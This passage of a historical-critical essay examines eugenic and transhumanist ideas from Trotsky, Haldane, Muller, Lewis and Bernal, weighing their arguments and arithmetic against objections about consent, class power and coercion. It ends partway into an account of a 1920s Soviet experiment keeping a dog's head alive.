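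He rejected Nazi race doctrine, since he expected the improvement to come from mixture. The last phrase is still ugly, because it implies that nobody then alive deserved the name, and Sterni had said much the same about all but a few million people on Earth. However, the article is cheerful journalism that ends with a prophecy about chewing gum, and Trotsky proposes no method in his remark on eugenics.

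The timescale of a century is easier to check. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve, that children inherit half of their parents' advantage over the average, and that the state lets only the top two-fifths of people become parents. Those parents would be about one standard deviation above the average, so ability would rise by about half a standard deviation per generation, or two over four generations. The average American of 2035 would then match someone in the top 2 or 3 per cent in 1935. That is a large gain but still far short of Goethe, and the state would have to forbid three in five people in every generation to have children. The assumption that children inherit half of the advantage is probably generous.

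The remark also cannot be excused as a view everyone on the left shared. Three months before Trotsky wrote it, Amberson (1934) had attacked eugenics as a class weapon posing as science in *The Swastika Sterilizes*, published in the American communist magazine *New Masses*, and had reported that Germany meant to sterilise between 100,000 and 200,000 people. Trotsky thought a socialist society could rescue the science from its abusers.

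Free-market writers take Trotsky's article as proof that planners can't stop at the economy. *Why Did Leon Trotsky Favor Eugenics?* (2017), published by the American Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), argues that anyone who wants to steer a whole nation must control who is born and who dies. This doesn't follow, because a planner can take births as given. Bogdanov's Martians run a planned economy while refusing on principle to limit births. FEE also wonders whether Trotsky wanted to breed out the "bourgeois mind" by sterilisation, but in his article he proposes sending unconvinced millionaires to a picturesque island, rent-free for life. FEE is right, though, that he moves from planning production to planning people as if the second were an extension of the first.

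### Markets and bodies

That step depends on an analogy between a body and a market. Marxists call a market anarchic because each firm decides for itself, and together they produce slumps that none of them wanted. Nearly all the cells of a body, by contrast, carry the same genes, and they don't compete for profit. Nerves and hormones use feedback to keep temperature, blood sugar and oxygen within narrow limits, much as the hourly tables guide labour on Bogdanov's Mars. Cancer is an exception, in which a line of cells grows independently of the rest. So a healthy body is unplanned, but it is much better ordered than a market, and possibly better ordered than any planned system.

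Trotsky could make a better argument. Natural selection does not tend to make people comfortable, especially after they have finished having children, so unplanned bodies have faults that people would like to be rid of, such as aching backs and hardening arteries. This is a good reason to repair particular faults, but it does not support the idea that being unplanned is itself a fault.

Repairs can also go wrong in unforeseen ways. Tanuro quotes Engels's warning that nature takes revenge for each human victory over it. People in Mesopotamia and Greece cleared forests for farmland and lost the moisture that the forests had stored. Changing human heredity can have similar effects. A breeder in the 1920s who set out to eliminate the gene for sickle-cell anaemia could not have known that a single copy of it partly protects people against malaria.

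In economics, Trotsky understood the value of a regulator that planners leave alone. He told his American readers to keep a stable gold dollar for the first years of their planned economy, because officials who also managed the currency could not tell whether the plan was working. He blamed many Soviet troubles on ignoring this. He could naturally have made a similar argument about the body, and perhaps that is what he meant by "within necessary limits".

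Tanuro finds Trotsky's tone contemptuous of whatever is physiological and uncontrolled in human beings, and sees no room in it for caring for what already exists. Trotsky's vocabulary of darkness, stagnation and crawling supports this reading. He does allow for wild tigers, but only where people command them to remain.

### Who the "man" is

"Man" is the subject of almost every sentence in these pages, but the word does not always refer to the same people. When man extends "the wires of his will into hidden recesses", he is a single person practising self-command. When man moves a mountain, he is humanity at large. When he practises artificial selection, he is neither, because some people are deciding whether others may have children. The Copenhagen speech again obscures this division when it says mankind "will regard itself as raw material", since some people would have to do the reshaping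 and others would be reshaped.

Marx raised this problem in 1845, when he objected to reformers who wanted to improve people by changing their upbringing. He said they forgot that the educator also needs educating, and so divided society into two parts, with one set above the other. Trotsky would presumably answer that teachers and doctors in a classless society have no separate interests. But a researcher's desire for a result can conflict with the subject's desire to stay well, even if the two are economically equal.

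Canel cites a 1938 essay in which Trotsky says that an end is justified if it increases "the power of man over nature" and helps to abolish "the power of man over man". Canel infers that Trotsky would accept biological engineering under communism, as long as it really did enlarge human potential. Canel himself adds that people would need practical wisdom to use it. The inference neglects the second part of Trotsky's formula. The two aims are compatible when nature means rivers and coal, but power over human heredity also gives some people more power over others, and Trotsky gives no rule for choosing between the aims.

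Consent would partly answer the objection that Trotsky's programme treats people as raw material. Adults who volunteered for experiments, as Bogdanov and the student Koldomasov did, would not be raw material in an objectionable sense. But Trotsky doesn't mention consent, and it would not have covered his whole programme, since neither children nor the unborn can give it.

### Parties without classes

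Trotsky predicts that people in a classless society will still divide into "parties", over a giant canal, the placing of oases in the Sahara, the weather, rival schools of music and the best system of sports. Powerful parties will form around methods of education. They will agitate, hold meetings and vote, but without bribery or betrayal, because nobody stands to profit. This is his reply to followers of Nietzsche who feared that solidarity would turn people into a herd.

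It is a fair reply to them, and the nearest he comes to a safeguard. Public argument would expose many bad experiments, and rival methods would at least give people something to compare. But a vote on which method to use doesn't settle whether the losers may keep their own children out of it. People who lose a vote on how to mould the next generation may also lose a good deal more than people who lose a vote on a canal. Trotsky assumes that everyone will be "equally interested in the success of the whole", which is least likely to be true of the people being experimented on.

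In the American article, Trotsky makes eugenics a matter for "vigorous electoral struggle" and debate in the newspapers. This is a real advance on 1923, when he did not say who would decide. He would share out printing presses and airtime according to votes, but he concedes that this may take little account of small but important groups, which are the groups that eugenic laws usually target. By 1935 more than twenty American states had compulsory sterilisation laws passed by elected legislatures.

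Another question is when the parties would be allowed to start. In the same chapter Trotsky says that the censor will rightly suppress any comedy that recommends returning to the old landowners' way of life. In 1921 he had supported a ban on organised factions within the Communist Party itself. Revolutionary literature, he writes, must be full of "social hatred", and love for one's neighbour will come under socialism. International Review, which admires the chapter, objects to this and sides with Rosa Luxemburg, whose Spartacus League rejected terror. The objection also matters for the bodily programme, because the institutions that would run it had to develop during the period of hatred.

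### A superman for everyone

Trotsky had not always used the word "superman" approvingly. At 21 he wrote a hostile obituary of Nietzsche, *On the Philosophy of the Superman* (Trotsky, 1900), for a Siberian newspaper. It described a superman who enjoys everything that others produce, owes them nothing, and leaves even the chore of governing to his inferiors. Trotsky thought the doctrine ideally suited stock-exchange adventurers and blackmailing journalists, who lived off society and needed a theory to justify doing so.

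In 1923 Trotsky applied the word "superman" to everyone, which partly answers his own earlier complaint. If the average person became a superman, there would be no class of drudges for supermen to live off, and people with the intellect of Aristotle would also be hard to deceive.

Trotsky's aim was universal, but any improvement of the body would have to start with somebody. The people who received it first would be cleverer and stronger than the rest, and well placed to decide how quickly to pass it on. Literacy took many centuries to spread from a few clerks to most people, and in the meantime those who could read had a great advantage over those who couldn't. To prevent such a division, Trotsky relied on classes disappearing before the serious work on human nature began. He doesn't consider that this work might then create a new class. Six years later Bernal thought it quite possible that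 altered and unaltered humans would separate for good.

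## Choosing who is born: Haldane and socialist eugenics

Trotsky mentioned artificial selection without describing a method. Haldane had already described one to the Heretics in Cambridge in February 1923, although it required a technique that did not yet exist. Times Higher Education's *Galactic gadgetry* reports that the book he made from the talk caused much controversy, which doubtless delighted its 31-year-old author.

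### From perversion to custom

In *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, Haldane (1924) wanted his audience to distrust their disgust at new biological inventions. He defined a biological invention as a new relationship between humans and other living things, or between humans, and counted six so far. Four were prehistoric: domestic animals, crops, the use of fungi to make alcohol, and a change in sexual taste that drew men's attention to women's faces and breasts. The two modern ones were killing bacteria and contraception. He argued that people greet a physical invention such as flying as an insult to some god, but that to those who first hear of it, "every biological invention is a perversion". The biological invention later becomes a custom and finally a ritual that nobody questions.

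Haldane's best example is milk. A cow produces it for her calf, and the oddity of people drinking it becomes clear if we imagine drinking one of her other secretions. Yet people who happily drank milk in 1923 found the idea of milking a cow by electricity slightly disgusting.

In vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg in a dish and place the embryo in a womb, has followed much the same course. It horrified many people when the first such baby was born in 1978. Pinteric (2025), in *The Idea of Ectogenesis in Daedalus; or Science and The Future*, reports that more than 500,000 babies conceived by this and related techniques are now born each year. But Haldane listed only inventions that lasted. In the 1920s the surgeon Serge Voronoff grafted slices of monkey testicle into ageing men, an operation that was at first scandalous, then fashionable, and finally ridiculed. Legislators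 in several countries treated compulsory sterilisation as ordinary public health, but later generations found it shocking. The likelihood that people will get used to a practice is therefore no evidence in its favour, even though their disgust is only weak evidence against it.

### The undergraduate's essay

Haldane put his main predictions into an essay that "a rather stupid undergraduate" reads to his supervisor 150 years later. The student begins with a purple alga, invented in 1940, that takes nitrogen from the air and doubles the wheat harvest. The resulting cheap food ruins the farming countries. A strain of the alga then escapes into the sea and turns the surface of the tropical Atlantic to jelly for two months. The accident turns out well because the fish multiply.

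In 1951 two scientists, Dupont and Schwarz, produce the first child by ectogenesis, Haldane's word for growing a fetus outside the mother's body. They take an ovary from a woman who died in an aeroplane accident, keep it alive in fluid and fertilise its eggs, but they don't work out how to nourish and support the embryo until the fourth year. France officially adopts the method and by 1968 is producing 60,000 children a year. The Pope and the Caliph condemn it. By the student's time it is universal, and in Britain women give birth to fewer than 30 per cent of children.

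Ectogenesis matters to eugenics because it lets a woman have far more children than the few she could carry, as artificial insemination lets a man father thousands. In the student's account, an ovary yields an egg every month for up to twenty years, and technicians can fertilise nine in ten of them, so one woman could have up to 216 children. France would have needed only about 5,600 ovaries for its 60,000 ectogenetic births a year. A country with a million births a year could produce 700,000 of them from about 65,000 women, fewer than one in a hundred of those of childbearing age. If the state chose fathers as strictly, and children inherited half of their parents' advantage, the average child born this way would be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average of the parents' generation. That is nearly three times the gain per generation under the scheme worked out earlier for Trotsky's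 Americans, in which three in five people could have no children.

The student reports startling advances in every generation, from more first-class music to fewer convictions for theft. Having an ovary removed is unpleasant, so becoming an ectogenetic mother is "an honour but by no means a pleasure", and the student thinks this helped to calm popular opposition. He doesn't say who chooses the parents, or what happens to people who don't meet the standard and want children anyway.

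The student adds that without ectogenesis civilisation would have collapsed, because the "less desirable" were having more children. Pinteric treats this as Haldane's own opinion, though elsewhere she cites the biographer Samanth Subramanian, who thinks the student allowed Haldane to avoid the ethical implications of his forecasts. On this point, at least, Haldane agreed with the student, since in *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* Haldane (1927) warned in his own voice that civilisation was in real danger from the overproduction of "undermen". The evidence since then is against him. Scores on intelligence tests rose substantially in many countries during the twentieth century, so whatever raised them, perhaps better schooling and health, outweighed any harm from differences in birth rates.

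Biologists have moved more slowly than the student expected. Pinteric notes that in 2017 a team in Philadelphia kept fetal lambs developing normally in a fluid-filled artificial womb, but that as of 2025 nobody had achieved complete ectogenesis. In vitro fertilisation does exist, but it arrived without the programme of selection. Most people who use it want a child of their own and would be dismayed to receive one descended from someone selected for talent, such as a great composer.

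### Haldane's doubts

Returning to his own voice, Haldane says ectogenesis is neither impossible nor improbable. He imagines voters changing the national character through selective breeding, with placards for "Smith and more musicians" and "Macpherson and a prehensile tail for your great-grandchildren". But he hopes that family life may be spared, and admits that his dreams may be bad ones. Even the student concedes that separating love from reproduction has been "by no means wholly satisfactory".

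Haldane's most serious doubt about ectogenesis is that it would be intolerable in combination with the existing relations between classes and sexes. He is still hopeful, because he thinks applied science magnifies injustices until people can no longer bear them. His example is the League of Nations, which governments formed because modern weapons had made war so terrible. He argues that a society able to manufacture children would likewise have to become just or perish, and he welcomes anything that forces this choice.

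This works only if the people who find an injustice unbearable have the power and time to end it. The League of Nations failed to prevent a second world war. A class that controlled the ovaries might not find the arrangement unbearable.

Russell made this objection in *Icarus*, where he feared that science would "promote the power of dominant groups", and he applied the point to eugenics. He predicted that a government with the right to sterilise the unfit would start with imbeciles, then come to treat opposition to itself as proof of imbecility. He also pointed out that scientists who propose reforms often imagine that people like themselves will run them, when ordinary politicians and officials will.

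American practice soon supported Russell's argument. In 1927 the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a poor young woman whom the state called feeble-minded. She had done adequately at school, and her family had put her in an institution after she became pregnant, by her account through rape. Russell's argument is strongest where somebody other than the parents decides, as in the Britain that Haldane's student describes. It doesn't show that every use of reproductive science will serve the rulers, since contraception gave many women more control over their own lives.

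In *Brave New World* (1932), Haldane's friend Aldous Huxley imagined a state that grows all its children in bottles and divides them into five castes. It produces the lower castes by splitting one embryo into as many as 96 identical ones and starving them of oxygen. The fictional student in Haldane's *Daedalus* had assumed that whoever controlled reproduction would use it to improve people, but Huxley's rulers need most people to be less capable.

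One of these rulers, Mustapha Mond, gives as his reason an experiment in which the government settled Cyprus with 22,000 members of the highest caste. Nobody would willingly do the menial work, and within six years civil war had killed 19,000 of them. Huxley invented the experiment, so it isn't evidence of how clever people would behave, and Bogdanov would have answered that they should share the dull jobs and build machines to do the rest. But it exposes a gap in Haldane's forecast, because technicians can select for any quality, and the most convenient qualities for a government may be docility and contentment.

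### "The Last Judgment"

The last essay in *Possible Worlds* shows what Haldane thought selection might achieve over a much longer time. Most of it is a broadcast, set about forty million years from now, that explains to infants on Venus how life on Earth ended.

The cause is tidal power. The moon raises tides, and their friction slows the Earth's rotation and pushes the moon outwards. In the story, people use so many tidal engines that the braking increases about fiftyfold. After nearly eighteen million years, the day has become as long as the month. The sun raises tides too, and people keep exploiting those until the day is longer than the month. The effect then reverses, and the moon begins to fall back towards the Earth, which tears it apart. The fragments bury the tropics and boil the ocean.

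The people of Earth knew for millions of years that this was coming. They lived for about three thousand years each, had bred away nearly all their sense of pain, and spent their time on love, art and flowers. Most cared less about the death of the species than about their own. A few hundred thousand decided that humanity should survive on Venus and began breeding themselves for it while still on Earth. Anyone unwilling could drop out. In ten thousand years they produced people who could live on a tenth of the Earth's oxygen, but adaptation to the heat took much longer. Of the 1,734 large projectiles they launched, eleven landed safely, and the first two crews died. The colonists then used synthetic bacteria to destroy all existing life on Venus, life that Netti in *Red Star* had also failed to consider. Bernal preferred surgery to breeding and would have considered this process unnecessarily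 slow.

Along the way, the colonists lose pride, any personal preference about mates, and pity, which the broadcaster has to define for the infants as an unpleasant feeling caused by the suffering of others. They acquire a sense that picks up radio waves, so everyone hears "the voice of the community", awake or asleep, and nobody can shut it out. When the last crew from Earth proves too different to interbreed with them, the colonists use its members for experiments. They are now breeding squat people a tenth of their own height for Jupiter, and they test each generation in centrifuges that kill the less suitable.

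The broadcaster doesn't much regret the people of Earth, because "happiness does not summate". Ten million happy people are not a million times better than ten, he says, but ten million people acting together are something that none of them could be alone. This is a poor reason for indifference. Even if nobody can add up happiness, each person who burned or drowned lost a life. The super-organism's achievements have value only if somebody enjoys them or if achievement is valuable in itself, and he never argues for the latter. He is also speaking for the winners. People bred without pity won't miss it, so their satisfaction is no better a guide than that of Trotsky's supermen would be.

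The story doesn't show that survival required any of this. Earth's people died because they kept running the tidal engines after they knew the consequences. They had wind power, and with foresight they could have stopped in time and stayed happy and alive. Nothing in the story suggests that people must give up pity to have foresight.

In an epilogue Haldane calls the colony "a monstrous ant-heap" and places his own ideal somewhere between Venus and Earth. A few pages later he writes that humanity will perish unless it proves that its destiny is in eternity and that the individual's value is negligible beside that destiny. This is close to the broadcaster's opinion. Perhaps Haldane disliked the colonists but could not think of an answer to them.

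### Lewis and the power of some people over others

C. S. Lewis, the Christian critic and novelist, thought the essay dangerous. He wrote in a 1938 letter that it had helped to provoke his first space novel, *Out of the Silent Planet*, because it had the "desperately immoral outlook" he wanted to attack. His villain, the physicist Weston, is ready to exterminate the natives of other planets so that humanity can live for ever.

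Lewis gave the argument in nonfiction form in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He claimed that humanity's so-called power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". A generation that controls heredity decides what its descendants will be, and they have no say. Each later generation has less freedom to choose, because its predecessors have already shaped its desires. Lewis expected one age, and within it a small group of planners, to gain this power over all the rest. He distinguished these planners from parents and teachers, who have always shaped children but passed on moral rules they believed applied to themselves too. The planners would be bound by no such rules and would decide which ones to instil, guided only by whatever impulses they happened to have.

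Lewis's argument goes too far if it applies to every change. A parent who has a child vaccinated exercises power over the child, but leaves it more able to live as it chooses. Descendants could also reverse some genetic changes if they kept the technique and the older genes. The argument is stronger where planners alter the wish to object, as the Venus colonists do by broadcasting to infants.

Haldane replied in "Auld Hornie, F.R.S." (1946), a hostile review of Lewis's three space novels for a Marxist journal. The title combines a Scots name for the devil with the initials for Fellow of the Royal Society. Haldane listed errors in the novels' astronomy and accused Lewis of slandering scientists. He took Lewis to believe that applying science to human affairs could lead only to hell, and suggested that this view suited people who stood to lose from social change.

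Lewis wrote a reply, which was published only in 1966, after both men had died. He said he was attacking the belief that the species must survive whatever it has to give up, even pity, happiness and freedom, and that he was not attacking scientists. He admitted that few writers stated this belief openly, but thought he could sense it approaching in "The Last Judgment". He had noticed, though, that Haldane's own ideal lay somewhere in between. On motives, he agreed that he would find it hard to welcome a change that might put him in a concentration camp, and added that Haldane might easily welcome one that put Haldane himself among the rulers.

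Lewis had the stronger argument. The colonists do lose pity, happiness and freedom, and Haldane's closing lines about the negligible individual are harder to explain away than his remark about the ant-heap. Haldane could fairly have replied that he had shown these losses openly, when an advocate would have had reason to hide them.

### Telling talent from privilege

Socialists who favoured eugenics thought they could answer Russell by abolishing the dominant groups first. They also had a scientific reason for wanting equality, which was that unequal upbringings make it hard to tell which differences are inherited. If doctors' children do better in exams than labourers' children, the difference may come from genes, or from food, books and quiet rooms. A state that bred from the best performers might therefore be selecting people who had grown up in better conditions, not people with better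 genes.

Geneticists express the problem in terms of heritability, the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences. If genes contribute one unit of variation and unequal upbringing contributes three, heritability is a quarter. If reforms cut upbringing's contribution to one unit, heritability rises to a half, although nobody's genes have changed. Anyone selecting parents then has a much better chance of choosing people whose advantage will pass to their children.

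The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations, made this argument to an international eugenics congress in New York in 1932. He developed it in *Out of the Night* (1935), adding that an unequal society also admires the wrong people. He thought that if Americans chose the fathers of the next generation, they would get a population of film stars, boxers and Al Capones. He proposed that under socialism women should volunteer for artificial insemination with the sperm of outstanding men. Within a century or two, he believed, most people could have the inborn quality of Lenin, Newton, Beethoven or Marx.

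The arithmetic is more plausible than it sounds. If every father were the ablest man in a thousand, mothers were average, and children inherited half of their parents' average advantage, ability would rise by more than four-fifths of a standard deviation per generation. After six generations, the average child would be as able as roughly one person in three million is today. But this requires every woman to volunteer in every generation and someone to identify the ablest men. It also assumes that useful genetic variation doesn't run out and that selection doesn't bring undesirable traits with it, as it often does in farm animals.

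Aleksandr Serebrovsky, a Moscow geneticist and a Marxist, had published a similar plan in 1929. He regarded a population's genes as a national resource, like oil or gold. He proposed to separate love from conception and to inseminate women with sperm from selected donors, each of whom might have a thousand or even ten thousand children. He suggested that the country might complete the Five-Year Plan in two and a half years if it could rid itself of hereditary disease.

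In *What is the Future of Civilisation?*, W. T. H. (1925) reviewed *Daedalus* for the Socialist Standard, the journal of a small British Marxist party, and questioned Haldane's talk of desirable people: "Desirable for what? Best for what?" He suspected that the professors meant the successful, and that he and his readers were among the undesirables. He asked who would set the standard, and doubted that anyone would apply it to the Duke of Westminster as strictly as to the village idiot.

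Muller's equality answers only part of this. It would help show which abilities people inherit, but no measurement can show which abilities a society ought to want. Haldane later raised another difficulty, using cattle as an example. A Jersey cow gives more milk than a Highland cow on good English pasture, but the Highland cow does better on a Scottish moor, so putting both on the same pasture shows only which one suits that pasture. Likewise, an equal society would discover only who flourishes under its own conditions, and might breed out people who would have flourished under different ones.

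In *Possible Worlds*, Haldane was more cautious about the politics of heredity than Muller. He cited pre-war figures showing that general labourers had 267 children a year per thousand married men under 55, compared with 103 for doctors and 95 for teachers. He accepted that mental capacity was strongly hereditary and considered this difference in birth rates harmful. But he blamed it on inequality, because the rich limited their families to protect inheritances and pay school fees, while the poor lacked contraceptives and decent housing. He argued that a consistent eugenist should therefore support abolishing inherited property and sending every child to a state school. This argument was partly a debating trick, and the essay also has a callous passage in which he uses deaths among black Americans and Indians to score points against racists.

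Haldane's case against eugenic laws was stronger. He wrote that any law that did not in practice apply to all classes would "probably be applied unjustly to the poor". Such a law would also work poorly, because unaffected people transmit many hereditary conditions. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a condition that appears only in those who inherit the gene from both parents. About one in 50 then carries a single copy without showing it. If the state sterilised every affected person, the frequency of the gene, *q*, would fall to *q*/(1 + *nq*) after *n* generations. Here *q* starts at 0.01, so it would take 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, to reduce the condition to one person in 40,000.

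Haldane extended this criticism in *Heredity and Politics* (1938). John Maynard Smith, in his introduction to Haldane's *On Being the Right Size*, describes his former teacher's early essays as "somewhat hereditarian" and thinks Marxism forced Haldane to reconsider human genetics. Haldane did not give up on eugenics altogether. In 1939 he signed a manifesto, written largely by Muller, which declared that people's inborn worth could not be compared until they had roughly equal opportunities, but still favored conscious selection afterwards.

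### How the Soviet programme ended

By then the Soviet government, the only one Muller had hoped would carry out the plan, had put an end to it. Serebrovsky's article was ridiculed, including in a long satirical poem by Demyan Bedny in the newspaper Izvestia in 1930, and he had to recant. The Russian Eugenics Society closed the same year. Muller still moved to the Soviet Union in 1933, and in May 1936 he sent Stalin his book with a letter. He promised noticeable results within twenty years, stressed that women would take part voluntarily, and argued that a generation of gifted children would help the country against its capitalist rivals.

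Muller's timing was bad. In June the government banned most abortions and began to promote large, conventional families. Nazi sterilisation had made human genetics politically suspect. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko was promising to improve crops quickly by changing their environment, and said the plants would pass the changes on. This was close to Engels's mistake about inheritance, but it suited officials who wanted results within a season or two. Stalin disliked Muller's book. Muller left the Soviet Union in 1937, and the police shot two of his Soviet colleagues, Israel Agol in 1937 and Solomon Levit, who had directed an institute of medical genetics, in 1938. In 1948 Lysenko won official backing to suppress genetics altogether. Haldane, by then a prominent Communist, avoided condemning Lysenko outright for some time, and the affair contributed to Haldane's break with the party.

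Muller's argument depended on a society without privilege, and he treated Stalin's Russia as close enough to one. Russell was right that the rulers would use their power over science for their own purposes, although in this case they used it against the eugenicists.

### Haldane in 1963

After the war Haldane grew more worried about accidental damage to human heredity. In a lecture that Time reported, he said that killing a tenth of humanity with atomic bombs might not destroy civilisation, but that radiation causing abnormalities in a tenth of the population very easily could. He thought people might learn to control their own evolution in a thousand years or so, though in *Daedalus* he had imagined it taking only 150. In 1949 he suggested that a hereditary blood disorder was common around the Mediterranean because its carriers, like those of sickle-cell anaemia, resisted malaria.

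In his last years, Haldane returned to the subject of the distant future at a London symposium. The Ciba Foundation's *Man and His Future* (1963) contains its papers and discussions. Julian Huxley gave the opening paper, and critics of transhumanism now cite his eugenics against it. Muller also attended and still argued for the use of selected sperm, which he now called voluntary "germinal choice".

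Haldane put some hope in cloning when he considered the biological possibilities for the human species over the next ten thousand years. Cloning would copy a person's whole set of genes instead of passing on a random half. According to an extract in *JBS Haldane*, he expected most clones to come from people aged at least fifty, who had had time to show their abilities, though athletes and dancers would be exceptions. He also expected people to make every possible mistake first and to "clone the wrong people (like Hitler)". The student in Haldane's *Daedalus* had described the chosen ancestors as undoubtedly superior and never mentioned a bad choice.

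Some of his ideas had hardly changed. He thought that a gibbon was better built than a human for life in weak gravity, and that gene grafting might give space travellers grasping feet or tails like those Macpherson's voters wanted. He also thought, as his Venus colonists had, that people with very short limbs would do better on Jupiter than people of ordinary build. But he now presented these as possibilities for particular environments, and he no longer claimed that selection was necessary to save civilisation.

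In the closing discussion Haldane repeated his old argument that science magnifies evils until everyone recognises them. He said he had been "rather complacent about it" when he made it forty years earlier, and that with atomic bombs everything was happening too quickly. He was conceding the main weakness of *Daedalus*, which is that the first full demonstration of an evil may kill people before they have time to learn from it.

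The immunologist Peter Medawar told the same meeting that he was most impressed by how widely its members disagreed, even within a single profession, and that he did not know what principles they could agree to teach. He was talking about education, but a committee choosing whose cells to copy would face the same disagreement, and its mistakes would take longer to correct than those in a syllabus.

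## Replacing the body and joining minds: Bernal's mechanised human

Haldane's colonists spent thousands of years breeding themselves for life on Venus. Bernal thought surgeons could change people far more, and within one lifetime. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, Bernal (1929) named three enemies of the rational soul: the physical world, the body, and people's own fears and confusions. McCray reports in *Worldly Devils* that London's Daily Herald announced the book in February 1929 with the headline "NO MORE SEX!" Bernal had in fact predicted that sexual energy would go partly into research but more into art.

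### One field at a time

Bernal begins by distinguishing "the future of desire and the future of fate", which he thinks people have always confused. They expect what they would like to happen, and out of habit they mistake accidents of their own society for permanent facts. In his view, desire is the larger source of error in forecasts of the near future, because people still care about those who will live in it. Habit is the larger source of error in distant forecasts, and even bold prophets tend to stop at some Utopia where nothing changes.

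Bernal takes his method of prediction from Charles Lyell, the geologist who explained ancient rocks by processes still at work. He reasons forwards from tendencies already visible, asking first how people will apply what they know, and then what further knowledge the same lines of research should bring. He leaves out discoveries nobody has yet imagined, though he admits that one of them could change the whole course of events.

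Developments in one field affect those in others, at rates nobody can predict. Bernal therefore follows one field at a time, treats the others as fixed, and combines the results at the end. The combined forecast has to be consistent, so it cannot have people controlling life chemically before they have very advanced chemical apparatus. One advance may also make another pointless. If animals could run directly on blood, for example, nobody would need a synthetic food industry.

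This is a sensible way to handle a complicated problem, but it works best where the fields affect one another only weakly, and body and mind affect each other all the time. When Bernal combines them, he concedes that changes to the body will have far-reaching effects on the mind, which people will probably still be unable to predict when they make the changes. He expects them to go ahead anyway, at the risk of wrecking "the whole organism".

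Bernal gives his scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance of coming true, but he offers no calculation. Suppose it needs five separate successes: colonies in space, a brain that lives without its body, nerves joined to machines, brains joined to brains, and synthetic brain cells. If these were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 87 per cent to give the whole scheme an even chance. That is very confident for 1929, when nobody had achieved any of them.

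In a November 1968 foreword to a new edition, Bernal noted that he had written the book before atomic fission, the laser and the electronic computer. Energy supplies had since grown well beyond his predictions, and space travel by rocket had become real. He considered the double-helix structure of DNA the greatest discovery in modern science. He still thought the chapter on the devil was the most important, but found it too Freudian, and he thought the concluding chapters needed the most alteration.

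Most of these were the kind of discovery his method leaves out. The computer matters most to the rest of the book, because Bernal gave brains and living tissue many memory and control tasks that computers now do without surgery. He mentions the computer only briefly in the foreword, as equipment for guidance and communication.

### A globe ten miles across

Bernal wanted people to leave Earth mainly to capture more sunlight. Even if they used all the solar energy that reaches the planet, he wrote, they would waste all but "one two-billionths" of the sun's output. His figure was close to the actual share, which is about one part in 2.2 billion.

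Bernal expected people to travel by rocket, though he could not see how a rocket would carry enough material to keep going. He also suggested a ship with acres of metal wings, pushed along by sunlight. Japan's IKAROS probe travelled between planets with a sail of this kind in 2010.

The settlers would live in a hollow globe about ten miles across, built mostly from asteroids. Bernal compares it to an enormous single-celled plant. A thin, transparent skin lets in sunlight, and a fluid like chlorophyll beneath it uses the light to make food. Below that are stores of solid oxygen, ice and carbon, perhaps a quarter of a mile thick, and then the machinery that regulates the air and recycles all waste. The inhabitants float in the middle, where they can fly with short wings, and if they move a cup of tea, the tea stays behind in the air. When a globe has grown enough, its people build another beside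 it, much as a cell divides.

Bernal claims that an interior eight miles across would hold as much usable space as a countryside 150 miles square with 50 feet of air above the ground. He was right, since the globe's interior comes to about 268 cubic miles and the countryside's air to about 213. Divided among 20,000 to 30,000 people, the interior would give each person a cube of air more than 1,000 feet on a side.

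Bernal was less careful about the engineering. He thought the globe would not be hard to build without gravity, but air at ordinary pressure pushes outwards with about ten tonnes on every square metre, so a steel wall would have to be nearly two metres thick to hold it in. The air would weigh about 1.3 billion tonnes, more than a thousand times as much as the small asteroid he proposed to start from. A globe would still be possible, but giving each person a smaller cube would make it much easier to build.

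Weightlessness is a bigger problem for the inhabitants. Bernal saw no reason why they would not adjust to it, but astronauts lose about 1 per cent of the bone in their hips every month. Later designers usually made their habitats spin, so that people would press against the floor. Bernal's mechanised humans would not lose bone this way, because machinery would have replaced their bodies.

Bernal relies on such changes before he argues for them. To the objection that life in a globe would be dull, he replies that people's interests will have changed, and that scientists already care more about their work than about their neighbourhood. This breaks his own rule that people should stay the same while he considers the physical world. He also expects that there would be "no more need for government than in a modern hotel". Unlike hotel guests, though, people in a globe could not just walk out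 if they disliked the management, and whoever ran the machinery would control their air.

### Surgery instead of breeding

In the next chapter, "The Flesh", Bernal argues that natural evolution is too slow to keep up with human inventions. Eugenists might produce beautiful, healthy, long-lived people, but these would still be the same species. Haldane's method of changing the germ cells could go further, perhaps as far as breeders have gone with dogs and goldfish. Bernal objects that breeding takes many generations and can never get beyond what flesh and blood can do. He adds that working on the germ cells directly would require isolating them first, which already means surgery.

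The discovery of the double helix, which Bernal praised in 1968, weakened the first objection. Biologists can now edit genes, and in 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug designed for his particular mutation. The drug changed cells in his liver, and his children would not inherit the change, but the case shows that selective breeding is no longer the only alternative to surgery. The second objection still holds, because genes cannot equip a body with devices such as a radio.

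Bernal then argues that people have long been adding to their bodies. An ape that picked up a stone had temporarily included a foreign object in its body. Clothes and spectacles are more lasting additions, though they stay outside the skin. He thinks the decisive step will be to put the foreign object inside. This comparison understates the change, because a person can take off spectacles of the wrong strength but could not as easily remove a faulty implant.

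Bernal also justifies removing existing parts of the body. He argues that, from the standpoint of the mind, a civilised worker's limbs are "mere parasites" that take nine-tenths of the energy in food and demand exercise as a kind of blackmail. The figure is too high, since the brain uses about a fifth of an adult's energy at rest, and the liver, heart and kidneys together use roughly twice as much. Even an accurate figure would count against the limbs only if thinking were the sole purpose of a life.

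### The dog in Moscow

Bernal tells a fable in which an eminent physiologist breaks his neck, or finds that his body has worn out, and has to choose between his body and his life. Bernal thinks he should keep his life, because "it is brain that counts", and a brain with a supply of fresh blood is alive. He says the experiment has already been done on a dog, which is "three-quarters of the way" to doing it on a human.

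Bernal names nobody, but he probably meant the work of Sergei Bryukhonenko and Sergei Chechulin in Moscow. Salon's *Russians who raised the dead* (2013), an extract from a book by Frank Swain, describes their machine, the autojektor. Two electric pumps drew used blood from a dog's severed head into a glass chamber that warmed and oxygenated it, then returned it to the head. When Bryukhonenko first showed the machine to Russian pathologists in May 1925, he could keep a head alive for about 100 minutes before the blood clotted.

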